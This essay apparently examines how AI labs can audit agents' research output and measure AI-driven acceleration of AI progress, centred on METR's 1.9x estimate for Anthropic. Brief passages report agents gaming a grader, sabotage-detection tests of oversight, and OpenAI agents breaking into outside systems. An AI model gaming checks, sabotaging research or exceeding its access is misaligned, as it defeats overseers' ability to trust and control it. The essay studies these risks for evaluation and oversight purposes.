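Setting λ = 1 gives the original 46%, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. The best λ here is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 47% with a standard error of 4.6 points. Without the grader, people would need about 119 audits to reach the same precision, so the grader's thousand verdicts saved the laboratory only 19 audits.

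A more accurate grader saves more human audits. If it wrongly passed five and wrongly failed five of every 100 results, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points. Without the grader, reaching that level would take about 200 human audits.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses the grader's two error rates. In the audit, the grader passed 91.7% of the good results (44 of 48) and 53.8% of the bad ones (28 of 52). If θ is the true share of good results, the grader's pass rate should be 0.917θ + 0.538(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.70 gives θ ≈ 0.43.

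The advantage of this approach is that the audit can come from another project with a different share of good work, as long as the grader's error rates are the same there. The disadvantage is that the estimate becomes very uncertain if the grader can barely tell good work from bad:

| Estimate | Share of good results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 70% | 1.4 points |
| People alone | 48% | 5.0 points |
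| Grader corrected by the audit | 46% | 5.3 points |
| The same with the best weight | 47% | 4.6 points |
| Grader corrected by its two error rates | 43% | 12 points |

The grader alone has the smallest standard error and the worst estimate, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

Even this poor grader can help sort the work. Of the results it passed, 61% were good, compared with 14% of those it failed. If the laboratory discards everything the grader fails, the share of good work rises from 48% to 61%, but the laboratory also loses one in twelve of the good results.

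### When the auditors are wrong

The calculation treats the human auditors' verdicts as correct, but auditors miss errors too. If they also passed a fifth of the bad results, the true share of good work would be about 33% instead of 46%. The standard error doesn't account for these missed errors, and auditing more results wouldn't correct for them.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people may disagree about whether a task was done well even after it is finished. A laboratory can have two researchers check some of the results independently and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the results, an error of five points on the corrected pass rate understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the disagreement about what counts as a pass.

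Audits also go out of date. A new model may make different errors, and the grader may catch fewer of them. The correction can change even faster if the laboratory trains its agents on the grader's judgments, since the agents may learn to produce whatever the grader passes. The pass rate would then keep rising, and only a fresh audit would show whether the work had improved. For the same reason, the laboratory has to keep the audited results out of training.

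A single correction can't show which kinds of work are good, either. If the laboratory divides 100 audits equally among ten kinds of work, the standard error for each kind is about 16 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a kind of work that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but not much more.

### Auditing where errors cost most

A laboratory cares more about some errors than others, so it shouldn't give every result the same chance of an audit. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 unread results are routine and 50 feed into a large training run, and the laboratory expects about half of each group to contain errors. An undetected error takes two hours to repair in routine work and 100 hours in the training run. A simple random sample of 100 results would include only about five of the 50 that feed into the training run.

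To estimate the total cost of errors as precisely as possible, statisticians use a rule called Neyman allocation:

audits in a group ∝ number of results in the group × standard deviation of the cost

The laboratory loses either zero or two hours on a routine result, with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 1 hour, and multiplying it by the 950 routine results gives 950. For a training-run result the loss is either zero or 100 hours, so the standard deviation is 50 hours, and multiplying it by the 50 results gives 2,500. Dividing the 100 audits in proportion to these products would give the training run about 72. Since it has only 50 results, researchers should check them all and use the other 50 audits for routine work.

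The laboratory then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall pass rate. Each audited routine result represents 19 results, while each audited training-run result represents only itself. If people pass 60% of the routine sample and 40% of the training-run results, the unweighted average of the 100 audits is 50%, but the correct overall rate is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59%.

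Every result needs some chance of being audited, including those that look trivial. If researchers never audit a category, they can't estimate its error rate by reweighting the results they did audit, and agents' results may end up in that category because somebody misjudged their importance.

### The value of dead ends

Negative results are especially hard to value without review. Valuing work by its cost makes a dead end worth as much as an equally expensive discovery, while valuing it by later use makes the dead end worth nothing, because nobody builds on it. A grader may mark a negative result as a failure because the agent didn't achieve the goal. A human auditor can check whether the idea really doesn't work, but may have to repeat much of the research.

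A correct negative result is worth the time it saves people who would otherwise have tried the idea. An incorrect one may cause them to abandon a good idea. Suppose agents test 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and reject all 90 bad ones but also three good ones. Without the agents, there was a 20% chance that people would have tried each idea, and each attempt would have taken 100 hours. The 93 rejections therefore save an average of 93 × 0.2 × 100 = 1,860 hours.

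But people would also have discovered some of the three good ideas. If each is worth 1,000 hours of research, the expected loss is 3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 600 hours, and the rejections are still worth 1,260 hours overall. If each is worth 5,000 hours, the expected loss is 3,000 hours, and the laboratory would have been better off without the rejections, even though 97% of them were correct.

These errors can last a long time. If an agent wrongly reports that something works, the next person to use it may find out, but a false report that something doesn't work makes people stop trying. The rejected detector paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study made this kind of claim.

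A laboratory could guard against this by having people or other agents retest some of the rejected ideas, chosen at random but with better odds for those that would be most valuable if they worked. It could also record what the agent tried alongside each negative result, so that people who read "three methods failed on one small dataset" know they could still try a fourth.

### Errors too rare for an audit

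Suppose one result in 1,000 contains a fault that wastes 5,000 hours, such as a corrupted evaluation that leads the laboratory to train its next model the wrong way. The 460 good results in the audit example might be worth three hours each, or 1,380 hours in total. On average, the fault would turn that gain into a net loss of 3,620 hours.

An audit of 100 random results has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. The laboratory would need to audit about 3,000 results for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it finds none in 100, it can only be confident that the rate is below about 3%, which is 30 times the rate that makes the month's work worthless.

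Auditing the most important work more heavily helps if the laboratory knows where such a fault would occur. If it doesn't know, it could plant errors and see whether its normal checks catch them. Chan and colleagues propose a version of this for sabotage. A company instructs an AI to subvert its research in a controlled setting, then reports the percentage of attempts that its oversight systems detect. A laboratory could do the same with ordinary mistakes, such as test questions that leak into the training data. This would show how well the checks catch the kinds of errors the laboratory thought to plant, but not how often agents make them.

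According to Infobae, Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave but that a single decision could have greater consequences as automation increases. Likewise, a laboratory's agents can make fewer research errors each month but cause more harm overall if each error spreads further before anyone notices.

Limiting the damage from a rare fault may be easier than estimating how often it occurs. If agents' results can be used only in a small trial run until a person has checked them, the fault might waste 50 hours instead of 5,000. The month's work would then be worth about 1,330 hours, and the laboratory could reasonably leave most of it unread.

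## How much does agent work speed up AI progress as a whole?

A laboratory can tell whether its models are getting better even if it leaves most of its agents' work unread. It can therefore measure how fast the models improve, compare that with an earlier period, and try to estimate how much of the change is due to AI, instead of counting the agents' work. An agent that finds a better way to train models adds a lot to this measure even if nobody reads its logs, while a week spent on a pointless analysis adds nothing.

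The measure is acceleration, the present rate of progress divided by the rate in a reference period. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 19, the acceleration is 1.9. It is harder to tell how much of the increase agents caused, because the company will also have hired people, bought chips and changed its methods.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

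The best evidence is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for training, headcount, spending on agents over time, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

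METR estimates from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that the company's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that isn't public. Most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

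They had reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research usually has diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Judging by the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the model's accompanying technical document) gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models.

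Using unreleased models can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company normally releases a model three months after training ends. If we date the old models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, 15 months of progress will seem to have taken 12, an apparent acceleration of 1.25 times. To avoid this, METR has to date all the models the same way.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

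The confidence interval doesn't cover every choice METR had to make. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. What used to be a year of progress would take Anthropic almost 11 months at 1.1 and about four months at 2.9.

When METR included models from other laboratories, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the trend for Anthropic alone could be the better guide to real ability. Only the first explanation is a reason to lower the 1.9 estimate.

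The reference period may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit to the data used one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Reasoning models were in use well before October 2025, so they don't explain why progress would speed up then. But Anthropic released its first one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month reference period. Suppose progress doubled at that point and hasn't changed since. The average rate over the reference period would be

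(11 × 1 + 8 × 2) ÷ 19 ≈ 1.42

and the rate since October 2025 would still be 2, for an apparent acceleration of 2 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 1.4. Nearly half of METR's extra 0.9 could therefore come from a change that happened before the period it is meant to describe. The real effect is probably smaller, since Epoch AI also found a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, and that jump would have raised the average for the reference period.

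Another of METR's doubts is that the index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, while Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly on messy work. But METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effect.

An average over the year can't show whether Anthropic is still speeding up. The average is 1.9 if its pace jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, but also if its pace rose steadily from 1.0 to 2.8 over the year. In the second case the company is now moving much faster, so the implications for 2027 are very different.

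### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The most obvious rival explanation is compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model's large jump in ability might have come from an unusually large training run. If so, progress would slow once Anthropic's compute returned to its usual trend. The analysis relied on a guess about the size of the run. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration.

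That still leaves better ideas, more staff and AI itself. METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the index, this gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This assumes that the contributions of AI and of everything else simply add up. We could instead ask how fast Anthropic would be moving today if AI had contributed nothing to the acceleration. Its pace would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18, and 1.9 ÷ 1.18 is about 1.6.

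The choice between these two calculations matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates:

| Total acceleration | Pace with AI's contribution alone, if AI's share is 50% | The same, if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The calculation also mixes two periods, since the 80% is for October 2026 and the 1.9 is an average for the whole year. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Finally, researchers already had some help from AI in the reference period. If AI made them 10% faster then, its total effect today is about 10% larger than these figures.

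The index measures only the models, so the 80% figure can't come from it. METR also relied on interviews and staff surveys, which it considers consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But METR finds them hard to interpret, so the estimate of AI's share is weak.

### From twelvefold productivity to a doubled pace

Anthropic's staff have reported steadily larger gains. The forum post *wunan's shortform* says that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. Staff then reported 4x for Mythos Preview in March 2026 and 12x for the best internal model in October. The Indian Express says the October figure was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

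Twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace can both be true if AI speeds up only some of the work that limits progress. By Amdahl's law, the required share p satisfies

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/12) = 2

which gives p = 6/11, or about 55%. The share refers to the time the work would take without AI. The calculation assumes that the staff are right about the 12x, that AI doesn't speed up the other 45% at all, and that all the work happens in sequence. The 45% could include waiting for training runs, deciding what to try, and anything else that the staff didn't have in mind when they answered.

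If only 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, the pace to explain is 1.7 and the share falls to about 45%. Greenblatt's formula gives quite a different picture, because in it the gain applies to all of the labour and compute stays constant. A labour gain of 12 would then multiply the pace by 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9. Here are both methods applied to each of the staff reports:

| Reported productivity | Pace if it applies to 55% of the work | Pace by Greenblatt's formula |
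|---|---|---|
| 2x (Opus 4.5) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4x (Mythos Preview) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 6x (Mythos 5) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 12x (best internal model) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | no limit |

We chose the 55% share to produce the 2.0 in the middle column. The questions and respondents also differed between reports. Still, the table shows that we can infer little about progress from the staff reports without a theory of what limits it. In the middle column, a sixfold rise in reported productivity increases the pace of progress by less than half.

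If Greenblatt's formula is right and the pace has doubled, the real gain in labour is a factor of about 3.5, and staff have overestimated it more than threefold. That would be unsurprising, since Infobae notes that people answered the Slack polls with little effort. Kwa's central estimate is that Anthropic's researchers were 2.5 times as productive in the spring, and the formula then gives a pace of about 1.7. This agrees with the figure from METR's assessment, but Kwa used the same formula and was describing an earlier quarter, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

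"Productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition, serial labour acceleration. By this definition, AI provides a fourfold acceleration if Anthropic would be equally happy to give it up and instead have employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, Anthropic is very unlikely to have reached that level. An employee who writes code four times as fast could honestly report a 4x gain even if their serial labour acceleration was far lower.

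### What Anthropic had published

In May 2026, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys when it reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the overly coarse answer options, and to Anthropic counting one missing answer as a no. It agreed with the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

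METR also thought that Anthropic's argument left out the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. A survey that asks whether a model can replace a researcher is badly suited to detecting this, because every respondent could say no even if the model had doubled the pace of their work.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

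METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The system cards that followed gave at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and then 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. The 1.5 was a lower bound, and the last figure, 1.9, rose because METR added more models, so the three figures don't show that the pace itself rose within a few weeks.

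The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to thresholds like 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra later wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a company that waits for proof that it has passed 2 could be well past it by then.

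### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted extensively. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

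Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says the exact size of the speedup is hard to determine. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also promises a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

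McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker reason to hide how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Anthropic could let a second group of evaluators read the full report and publish their own estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share, without revealing the evidence. If the two groups disagreed widely, readers should trust the 80% estimate less.

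### OpenAI's index

OpenAI reports that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

Dividing OpenAI's 16.4 points by Epoch AI's 14 gives about 1.17, but this ratio doesn't measure OpenAI's acceleration because Epoch AI's trend covers the best models from all developers. The trend's period also includes most of OpenAI's, and this overlap can hide a good deal of acceleration. For example, suppose the 14 is an average over two years and progress in the second year ran at OpenAI's 16.4. The first year must then have averaged 2 × 14 − 16.4 = 11.6 points, and the acceleration is 16.4 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 1.4.

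The 1.4 is only an illustration, because OpenAI and Epoch AI may score the same model differently. Still, OpenAI's figures don't contradict METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. OpenAI wants laboratories to publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. Growth rates would be much more useful as such a sign if every company reported them for the same benchmarks and the same two periods.

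### Benchmarks and real work

Naam doubts that progress on benchmarks carries over to research. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from the models' index scores using METR's time horizons. By his calculation, the predicted length is 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The lengths forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI self-improvement, are 111 and 114 times the actual lengths.

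OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, so the length of task they could complete 80% of the time was presumably under two hours. If it was one hour, the prediction from benchmarks would have been 33 hours, and planning next year's staffing around that prediction would be an expensive mistake.

Agents could be less capable in real work than on benchmarks and still improve just as fast. If the tasks they could do in real work were always 1/33 as long as those on benchmarks, both lengths would double in the same time, and METR's 1.9 would apply to both. One of METR's *Notes* describes a similar discount for software, where project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a benchmark's tests. If such a discount grew over time, task length would grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks.

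Naam has some evidence of a growing gap. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and during it OpenAI restricted its agents after they had broken into outside systems. Researchers may also have begun to delegate harder tasks. His comparison is a strong reason not to use the index to forecast what agents will do alone. It is weaker evidence on whether AI has already sped up research, because most of that gain may not depend on agents working alone.

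### Can AI that is bad at research speed it up?

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that laboratories can go faster without an artificial researcher, by shortening the loop in which a person has an idea, tests it and learns from the result. AI can help by writing the code for an experiment, finding suspicious logic, fixing minor problems with a run, and alerting researchers when something looks wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and laboratories can train models on them using records of how their own staff work. Training models to have good ideas is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.

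Suppose one research loop takes a day to think of an experiment, three days to code it, two to run it and one to analyse it. If AI cuts coding and analysis to half a day each, the loop shrinks from seven days to four, and the researcher completes 1.75 times as many loops in the same period. The AI in this example doesn't come up with any of the experiments, so it would score zero on a test of completing the whole project alone, both before and after the improvement.

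The gains at Anthropic, which came mainly from assistance, support the argument. McCandlish also interprets METR as concluding that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

Tests of autonomous research are still relevant to this kind of speedup. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the loop in the example would take three days, so this kind of assistance could speed it up by at most 2.3 times. A larger speedup requires AI to help choose the experiments or make them shorter, and these tests are one way to find out whether it can. Several of the tasks on the list, such as monitoring a run, are also small pieces of delegated work, and an agent that needs constant correction on them will save its user less time.

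Agents' weak performance on a test of autonomous research is poor evidence that a laboratory hasn't sped up. It is more useful for estimating how much further the speedup can go while people still choose the experiments.

### When faster research produces better researchers

Whitfill and Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), another of METR's *Notes*, discusses a paper on whether the feedback between better models and faster research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

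A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each generation of models takes h times as much research as the previous one, because the easy improvements are gone, and each new generation makes research s times as fast. Then

time to the next generation = time to the last one × h ÷ s

Each generation arrives faster than the one before if s is larger than h, and more slowly if s is smaller, even though each is better at research than the last.

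Suppose the last generation took six months, h is 1.2, and the next model doubles the productivity of Anthropic's staff from 12x to 24x. If AI speeds up only 55% of the work, the pace rises from 2.0 to 2.1, so s is 1.05 and the next generation takes almost seven months. By Greenblatt's formula, s is 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 and the next generation takes just under five months. **The same gain in productivity can lead to faster or slower progress, depending on what else limits research.** More chips and staff would speed up progress in both cases by raising s.

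This makes METR's search for bottlenecks at least as important as its estimate of the current pace. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

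Forecasts vary accordingly. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. Todd's extrapolation extends Anthropic's automation data, which depend heavily on where the company draws the line between collaborating and leading. A simpler model that Kwa published in February 2026 put 99% automation of AI R&D at around 2032, and neither forecast follows from the 1.9 figure.

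### One index, two kinds of work

An index can't separate work that AI assisted from work delegated to it, because a model's score is the same either way. Suppose AI has added 0.7 to Anthropic's pace. Assistance might account for 0.6 and delegated work for 0.1, or the reverse. METR needed interviews to learn that most of the contribution comes from assistance. If agents working alone came to account for half of it next year, the index might not change.

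Assistance and delegated work also depend on each other. Suppose a laboratory's pace is 1.0 with neither, 1.3 with assistance alone, 1.1 with delegated work alone, and 1.7 with both, because researchers who get help with their code think of more experiments for agents to run. Removing delegated work would lower the pace by 0.4, and removing assistance would lower it by 0.6. These add up to 1.0, although the total gain is only 0.7. A company could truthfully credit delegated work with 0.4 (the drop if it were removed now) or 0.1 (the gain if it were used alone).

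To measure the difference, a laboratory would have to change one kind of work and leave the other alone. For a few months, it could require randomly chosen teams to keep a person engaged whenever they use agents, and let the others delegate as usual. The laboratory couldn't use the index to compare the teams, because they all contribute to the same model. It would have to train small models with and without each team's changes to see which teams' changes improved them more. It would also have to keep the restricted teams from using the results of their colleagues' agents.
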